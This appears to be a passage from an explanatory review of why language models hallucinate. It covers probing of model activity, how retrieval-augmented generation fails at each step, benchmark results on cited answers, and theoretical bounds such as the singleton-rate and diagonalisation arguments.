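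Cavus and colleagues doubt that these neurons are special. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, and repeating the procedure on resampled data gave partly different neurons. The information is probably spread over a larger group of neurons, and the method picks only a few of them.

### What a probe can detect, and where it stops working

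The wording of the answer about Karpathy doesn't show that it is wrong, but a probe of the model's internal activity might. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a small Gemma chat model, using only questions it had answered rather than declined. A single feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The model therefore tended to give wrong answers when a feature associated with missing information was more active than usual.

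Researchers disagree about whether a probe still works when the subject changes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested the kind of probe Gao and colleagues used, covering six subjects and five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject a probe was trained on and 0.56 on the others, which is little better than chance. Cavus and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87 when they trained probes on one kind of question and tested them on another, using general trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches.

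The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included judging the sentiment of financial news, finding security flaws in code and making moral judgements. A wrong label in those three tasks need not involve a missing fact. A probe trained on failures of factual recall therefore seems able to detect similar failures in another field, but there is little reason to expect it to detect every kind of mistake.

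A probe may need adjusting even when it is only applied to a different kind of factual question. The classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on biomedical questions still ranked trivia answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63. But it did no better than chance at labelling each answer true or false, because the cut-off that suited biomedical answers did not suit trivia. Using a probe on a new subject would require checked answers from that subject to set a new cut-off. It would also require access to the model's internal activity, which usually only the provider has if the model is closed.

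### What this means for the two views

These findings partly support the retrieval view, because models often contain information about whether they can answer and fail to use it, much as they fail to recall stored facts. However, using this information better would mostly replace false answers with abstentions. It would not help a model name a paper that Karpathy did write. The number of right answers would therefore rise little, even if users saw far fewer false statements.

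The generation view better explains why the false answer appears. The same Claude model guessed a sport when it was continuing a text and declined when it was acting as an assistant, so the missing fact alone did not determine whether it answered. Gao and colleagues found that their classifiers still worked on the base models, and that later training had changed the selected neurons relatively little. They see this as evidence that hallucination begins in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because pretraining could also produce neurons that merely reflect how difficult a question is.

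Models give some false answers even when they have the relevant facts and the names are familiar. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a scientist that fitted two similar people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked the models to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. Many errors remained even when the model stated the relevant facts correctly in answer to separate questions. The researchers suggest that common associations in the training data outweighed the deciding fact, though they did not look inside the models. A signal that a name is unfamiliar would not prevent such errors, because the model can choose the wrong person even when both names are familiar.

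## Does giving a model search or documents remove the errors?

If a model never stored a fact, or can't recall it, software can still put a page containing that fact into its input. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is the most practical remedy that follows from the view that hallucination is failed retrieval.

Search works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have one short, indisputable answer. About 3% of SimpleQA's entries contain errors, so there is almost no room for improvement. But search still leaves many errors when people ask chatbots questions that need several documents, a long answer or an exact citation.

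### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a tenant in Wales asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give to end a tenancy. A typical system answers in six steps, and each can fail in a different way.

1. Query. The model turns the question into search terms. If it searches for "landlord notice period UK", it has dropped the word that matters most.
2. Fetching. A search engine or database returns candidate pages. Some systems match words. Others convert every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and look for the closest ones. The page with the Welsh rules may not be among the results, or it may be a PDF that the software can't open.
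3. Ranking. The software sorts the candidates and keeps the top few, because the model's input has limited room. An old page about England may push out the current page about Wales.
4. Reading. The model processes the passages together with the question. It may miss an exception halfway down the page or combine two rules that apply to different tenancies.
5. Answering. The model's weights still influence every token of the answer. It can add a figure that appears in none of the passages, or answer when the passages contain no answer at all.
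6. Citing. The model attaches a link. The link may lead nowhere, or to a genuine page that does not support the sentence.

In every case the tenant sees a wrong notice period with a link beside it, but the developer's fix depends on which step failed. Better search terms can fix the first step, and a better search engine can fix the second and third, but neither helps a model that misreads the right page.

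### How the errors add up

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on each part. Let $r$ be the chance that the software fetches the right document, and $u$ the chance that the model then uses it correctly. If the right document is missing, let $g$ be the chance that the model answers anyway, and $w$ the chance that such an answer is wrong. The share of questions that get a wrong answer is then

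$E = r(1-u) + (1-r)gw$

The first term covers cases where the model had the right document but misused it, and the second covers cases where it answered without the right document. The formula assumes that a model with the right document never abstains.

With the invented values $r = 0.9$, $u = 0.95$, $g = 0.8$ and $w = 0.75$, the software finds the right document for 900 out of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 45 of those wrong. The model answers 80 of the other 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. In total, it gives wrong answers to 105 questions, or 10.5% of the 1,000.

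A developer could improve the search, raising $r$ to 0.97, or train the model to abstain more often when the document is missing, lowering $g$ to 0.2.

| Invented scenario | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 87.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Better search ($r = 0.97$) | 92.75% | 6.65% | 0.6% |
| More abstention ($g = 0.2$) | 86.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 92.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

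Better search and more abstention remove about the same number of errors, but better search also produces many more correct answers, while more abstention loses a few correct guesses. Even with perfect search, 5% of the answers would still be wrong because the model misuses the correct document one time in twenty.

Better search can even add errors. Each extra percentage point of $r$ changes the error by $(1-u) - gw$ points, which is −0.55 in the starting scenario. If the model almost always abstained without a document, say with $g = 0.05$, each extra point would instead raise the error slightly, because harmless abstentions would be replaced with answers, one in twenty of which would be wrong. A company that cares mainly about avoiding false statements and one that cares about right answers could therefore disagree about whether the search engine was an improvement.

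The formula also treats the four numbers as independent, but a model may become more willing to answer when it receives documents, even the wrong ones.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two terms of this sum experimentally. They call the supplied text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a plausible, definite answer. If someone asks what country Ali lives in, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer in the text doesn't have to be true, so an outdated page can be sufficient.

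The researchers used a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer each question. It was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. They then gave several models questions from three existing tests. One of these, Musique, supplies 20 passages with each question and requires combining facts from several of them. The supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions. Raising the limit on supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

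The documents made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this decline is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also often gave a wrong answer when the documents didn't contain enough information. All of Gemini's wrong answers with documents were to questions it had abstained on without them.

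Joren and colleagues advise against making the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient, because the models still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model could answer without the text, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes/no question. In other cases the text supplied only part of what was needed. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described the game and mentioned that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

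The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of answered questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models got right by 2 to 10%, though for one Gemma model on Musique, adding the label did no better than the confidence estimate alone. They also trained open models on examples where the answer was "I don't know", but these models still gave false answers more often than they abstained.

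Sufficient text did not guarantee a right answer either. The larger models usually got these questions right, but when they failed, they more often gave a wrong answer than abstained. The smaller models often gave wrong answers and often abstained. These results are hard to turn into a clean estimate of $u$ because the document and the test's official answer sometimes disagreed, so a model may have read the document correctly and still been marked wrong. In many cases, the researchers could not tell where the error came from.

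These models are from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more readily. Instructions also affect how often models abstain. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of which came with missing, incomplete or contradictory evidence. Without any instruction about abstaining, the models answered when they should have abstained on 30 to 50% of the questions. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut this to between 0 and 6%, but two of the models then declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. The reduction is large, although with 50 questions a single answer changes the rate by two percentage points.

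Contradictory sources were the hardest case. Hintsanen also built a filter that blocked an answer if it changed when the model repeated or reworded the task, or if it shared few words with the documents. On questions where two sources disagreed, the filter let through 70% of the answers from the two GPT-4o models. The models had picked one source and kept repeating it, so the answer looked stable and well supported. Some of these answers may have been true, since one of the sources could have been right. But a reader who saw only the answer would not have known that the sources disagreed.

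### Real sources, unsupported claims

The HalluHard experiments are closer to how people use chatbots for research. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from a set that Magesh and colleagues used to assess commercial legal research tools. After the chatbot's first answer, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each time telling the chatbot to cite sources for its factual claims.

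For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each subject and up to five claims from every answer. A judging system built on GPT-5-mini searched for each cited source, opened the full text, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination. For programming, the system checked the whole response and flagged it if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

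The table gives the percentage of checked claims that failed, or of whole responses in the case of programming.

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

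Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. The improvement was largest in research and medicine. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, as did Claude in programming. Those two increases are probably noise, since GPT-5.2's rate in law without search ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% when the researchers changed only how long it thought before answering. Still, search didn't visibly help in either case.

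These percentages count a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they do not mean that Claude made false statements 60% of the time. Without search, the model has to recall both the fact and a document that supports it, which is much harder than recalling the fact alone. Some of the improvement comes from better citations, not truer statements. The judge is also imperfect. In a check on ten responses, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

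Separating the two kinds of failure is more informative than the total. These are the percentages for the research questions:

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that don't exist. But about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the cited paper said. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. The paper says that the answers should not change over time. A reader who clicked the link would find a real paper on the right subject, and would have to read it to notice the mistake. Search has made this kind of error harder to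 spot, because an invented reference at least gives itself away when someone looks it up. (Whether people do look it up is a separate question.)

One reason for the unsupported claims is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models may have seen a title and a summary and filled in the details from memory. In these cases the software found the right document but delivered only part of it, so the error could be counted in the arithmetic above as a failure of either fetching or use. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading.

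Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, which the arithmetic does not account for. Between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The model receives the whole conversation as input each time, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it continues. But in programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

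In a separate experiment without long answers, the researchers asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, and about ones they had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was made up, and invented more when it was real but obscure. This fits the earlier finding that a half-familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline. It also suggests that $g$ is high for subjects on which a search is likely to find few pages.

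Both companies' models in this test date from 2025. Within each company's range, the more capable models did better, so current models probably have lower error rates. Measuring how much lower would require new runs, and a model with better recall would still need to open the PDFs.

### Search in everyday use

Google's FACTS benchmark also compares models with and without search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

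| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. The scores also measure accuracy, so a low one can reflect many abstentions as well as many false answers. The models' scores differ by up to 46 percentage points when they answer from memory but only 11 with search, as one would expect if documents can make up for most of what a model doesn't remember. Even so, every model failed to give a right answer to at least 16% of the search questions.

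How much search can help depends on the subject. In 2025 OpenAI measured the share of wrong claims in long answers from seven of its models with browsing switched off. The share ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the test, so at the lower end there were very few errors for search to correct.

News is harder than most subjects because the facts are often newer than the training data, so the model must rely on what it finds. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI gave six models web search and asked them questions about news reports. They concluded that finding the relevant reports was the weakest step. The first three steps therefore seem to be the main problem for news. In HalluHard's research questions, by contrast, the models had usually found a real paper but then claimed too much for it.

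In 2025, the EBU and BBC ran a study of AI assistants' news answers involving 22 public service media organisations in several countries. Journalists reviewed the answers and assessed sourcing separately from the accuracy of quotations, the mixing of opinion with fact, and missing context. This separation is sensible, as in HalluHard, because an answer can quote an article correctly but link to the wrong place, or link to the right article but misquote it. The researchers also separately analysed over-confidence and the sourcing problems of Google's Gemini.

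Links were a known weakness by then. TechRadar, citing research by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported that ChatGPT often linked to the wrong article or to a site's homepage, or gave no citation at all. Readers sent to a homepage have to search for the article again themselves, even though the link isn't false.

The British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects such as money and law. According to The Independent, they included Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Briefly's *Brits believe the bots even though they spout nonsense* reports that Perplexity scored highest at 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI scored lowest at just over 50%. Which? did not run the same tools with search off, so the scores measure how well the products did but don't identify which step failed.

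In 2026 the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand, covering simple facts as well as subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a statistic. Several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, the same mistake the hypothetical tenant in Wales would have encountered.

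Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly also shows whether its answers are consistent, which a single test can't. If it is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a correct answer in a benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. Full Fact found only a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Search adds sources of variation beyond the random choice of tokens, since the query, the pages and their ranking can all change from day to day.

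### What better retrieval can and cannot remove

Better retrieval removes a large group of errors, those where the model lacked an answer that was on a current, accessible page. It also removes most invented references. This strongly supports the retrieval view, at least as practical advice.

A system can find an outdated page, read it correctly and cite it accurately, and still tell the user something false because the rule it describes has since changed. HalluHard would not count this as a hallucination if the page supports the claim, and Joren and colleagues would call the page sufficient, but a user who relies on the answer is still misled. Checking the answer against the page would not catch the error, but checking dates and preferring official sources, which are both improvements to retrieval, would help.

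Fan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing claims that go beyond their source, because a system can spend more computation on opening the documents and comparing each claim with the text. They are less optimistic about obscure facts, since new ones keep appearing. Some facts, such as the birthday of a private person, may not be on any page. Even a better search engine would then return nothing, and the model would still have to generate "I don't know" instead of a date.

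## Does the way models learn and generate text make false statements unavoidable?

If no page records a person's birthday, a model asked for it can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes the model towards guessing. Some researchers go further and argue that every possible language model must hallucinate.

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean that training pushes models towards error, that every model gives a false answer to some input, or that chatbots will often be wrong in everyday use. Researchers have proved versions of the first two claims under stated assumptions, but neither proof implies the third.

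### Generating a statement and checking one

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid statement with checking whether a given statement is valid. A language model can also be used for checking, because it gives every text a probability. This check accepts a statement if its probability is above a cut-off and rejects it otherwise. If the model often misclassifies statements this way, it must also generate errors.

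The proof uses these quantities:

- $V$ is the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of texts in each set. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- $p$ is the distribution of the training text, in other words how probable each text is there. It contains no errors, so $p(E) = 0$.
- $\hat{p}$ is the distribution that the model has learned. The error rate $\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$ is the probability that a text it generates is wrong.
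- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the classification test consists of valid texts drawn from $p$, and the other half of errors picked from $E$ with equal probability. The cut-off is $1/|E|$.
- $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$ is the calibration term, where $T$ is the set of texts that the model rates above the cut-off. It compares how often the model generates such texts with how often they occur in the training distribution.

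The theorem is

$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$

The proof covers the two mistakes a classifier can make. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

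The classifier can also reject a valid text. Let $B$ be the set of all texts at or below the cut-off. The valid texts in $B$ make up $p(B)/2$ of the test, so doubling their contribution gives $p(B)$. The model generates texts from $B$ with total probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

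Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and must answer with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

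If the model has learned the date and always gives it, the classifier makes no mistakes. The bound then falls below zero and permits a model without errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove the same result for models that answer questions. That version replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound is therefore most informative for questions with many plausible wrong answers, such as those asking for dates or names, and useless for yes/no questions.

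### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

A model with a large $\delta$ could avoid all errors, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping $\delta$ small. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A small $\delta$ is a weaker requirement, since $\delta$ compares the model with the training text at only one cut-off. Even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it.

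Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text. Suppose a developer multiplies all the probabilities above the cut-off by a number $s$ and then rescales everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

$-p(T)\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(T) + 1 - \hat{p}(T)\big)$

At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small $\delta$.

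On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These results fit the argument but do not test it directly. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration on an exam differs from calibration over the facts a model generates.

### Estimating how much a model has never seen

The misclassification rate depends on the subject, so the theorem alone does not give an error rate. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the misclassification rate depends on how many are missing from the training data.

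Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next item drawn will be of a kind not yet seen in the sample, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. Turing's method estimates a 12% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.

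Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to facts. They call a fact arbitrary if no rule lets a model work out whether it is true, such as that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A systematic fact, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, follows a rule that a model can learn. They proved that a calibrated model generates false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunches.

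Their proof covers models that generate text without being given a question and never abstain. It also assumes that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, one error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound becomes vacuous.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and abstentions. In their Theorem 3, each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all the other answers. The training text either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

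$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with $N$ allows for chance variation in the training sample.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that the right answers to unseen questions cannot have influenced the model, so they can be treated as if someone picked them after training. Whatever the model has learned, its classifier will then misclassify, on average, half of the test on these questions. The earlier theorem doubles this fraction, so the whole missing mass turns into errors, apart from the small terms. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but anyone with the training data can estimate it by calculating the singleton rate.

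### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which concern people whose birthday appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and calibration is perfect ($\delta = 0$). The lower bound is

$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} \approx 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.180$

The model must therefore give a wrong date in at least 18.0% of cases. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate in this example is at most 20.1%. That model memorises every answer in the training data. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise it names a random date.

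The result depends on the amount of data. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Training examples | Allowance for chance in the lower bound | Lower bound | Error rate the memorising model can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

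The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples mentioned 2 million well-known people 40 times each, then 20 million of the 22 million people in the data, or 91%, would appear only once.

The theorem also allows a model to get the birthdays of those 20 million people right, as the memorising model does. Its errors concern people who are absent from the data, and the singleton rate estimates how often users ask about such people. That estimate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate can be higher.

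Adding "I don't know" to the training data would not solve the problem either. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as "I don't know" appears in the text. If the text usually includes a date for people like the one in the question, the model will usually produce a date too.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. They first used very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained them on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the share of singletons because the models also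 became less calibrated, which the theory allows for.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training examples twice. Doing this to about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases, although the singleton rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that calibration matters, since the repeated examples added no facts.

The results were less consistent in neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models on invented biographies. In one, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, but it would have kept improving under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10%, and late repetition increased it.

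The sizes of these effects varied a lot between models and datasets, so Miao and Kearns draw only qualitative conclusions. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effects, but we cannot use them to estimate the error rate of a chatbot trained on a large part of the web.

### The exception of invented references

The singleton bound doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in the training data. An article may be listed on its author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in the references of other articles. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, and so should the lower bound on errors.

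Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The theorem sets only a lower bound on the error rate, so the invented references do not contradict it, but they need another explanation. The researchers suggest that the models represent publications poorly, because a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, since the weights must store much besides titles. They concluded that consulting a database could help even if it contained only information from the training data.

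This exception favours the retrieval view, because the titles were available during training and the model either did not encode them or cannot recall them. The exception also limits how much of the problem the singleton argument can explain.

Other errors come from poor models. An earlier version of the paper, which OpenAI published in September 2025, included a test that asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, the model answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The spelling of the word is a systematic fact, so the error was not made unavoidable by a shortage of data.

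The design of some older models does make certain errors unavoidable. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. A model that uses more of the sentence does not have this problem.

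### The claim that every computable model hallucinates

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, and their proof needs no assumption about calibration or rare facts. They treat a language model as any computable function from text to text, and the ground truth as another computable function. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

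The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three yes/no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a computer can generate the list. If the ground truth for each question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

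The proof is valid, but Xu and colleagues choose the ground truth so that the models get it wrong. They do not show that questions about birthdays, notice periods or band names have a ground truth of this kind. Their conclusion applies to a model that people use as a general problem solver, where any computable function might be the ground truth.

They also list specific tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time. One is to write out every string of a given length from a two-letter alphabet. This soon takes too long, because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. But a model that runs out of time does not have to invent an answer. OpenAI's earlier paper gives the example of a model that cannot decrypt a message and can validly say "I don't know".

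Xu and colleagues accept two limits to their result. A model that never answers never hallucinates, although they argue that a useful model must answer some questions outside its training data. Their theorem about all computable models also does not apply to a model that uses outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, because that model has another source of information about the ground truth.

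Others have drawn stronger conclusions from similar proofs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses diagonalisation to argue that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an argument that a model cannot reliably detect its own hallucinations because doing so would require solving the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case.

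### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to these proofs in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs but point out that those inputs may almost never occur.

Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions. Yet it would give a wrong answer only about once in every million questions asked, since the probabilities from question 21 onwards add up to $1/2^{20}$.

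Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not a limit from computability theory.

Their own result is no more practical. The algorithm in their proof, Rote Memorizer, stores questions with their answers and returns an empty text for any question it has not stored. To be reliable on questions up to a given length, it needs to have seen nearly every such question that users might ask, so the required data grows exponentially with the length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge.

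The reply still refutes the step from "infinitely many" to "often". It does not refute the singleton bound, which concerns how often errors occur when the training data is incomplete. That bound is therefore more relevant to chatbots, even though it covers fewer models.

### Generation in the limit

Another line of theory concerns whether an algorithm can learn from examples to generate only valid text. In "generation in the limit", an adversary secretly picks an infinite set of texts from a collection of sets that the algorithm knows. Texts in the chosen set count as valid. The adversary reveals them one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a valid text not yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if it eventually stops making errors.

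Suppose, for example, that the collection contains the set of multiples of 1, the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 3 and so on. The adversary picks the multiples of 2 and reveals 12. Several sets contain 12, but each of them also contains every multiple of 12, so the algorithm can answer 24, then 36, and never make an error. But if it always did this, it would produce only one in six of the even numbers.

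Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable collection (one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), an algorithm can generate text with only a finite number of errors. But the algorithm might produce only a tiny part of the valid texts, and other researchers have since studied the trade-off between avoiding errors and covering the full range.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied collections too large to number in this way. For every error rate above zero, they found a collection that an algorithm can generate at that rate but not at any lower one. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct text. In other cases, an algorithm makes infinitely many errors, but their share of its output shrinks towards zero.

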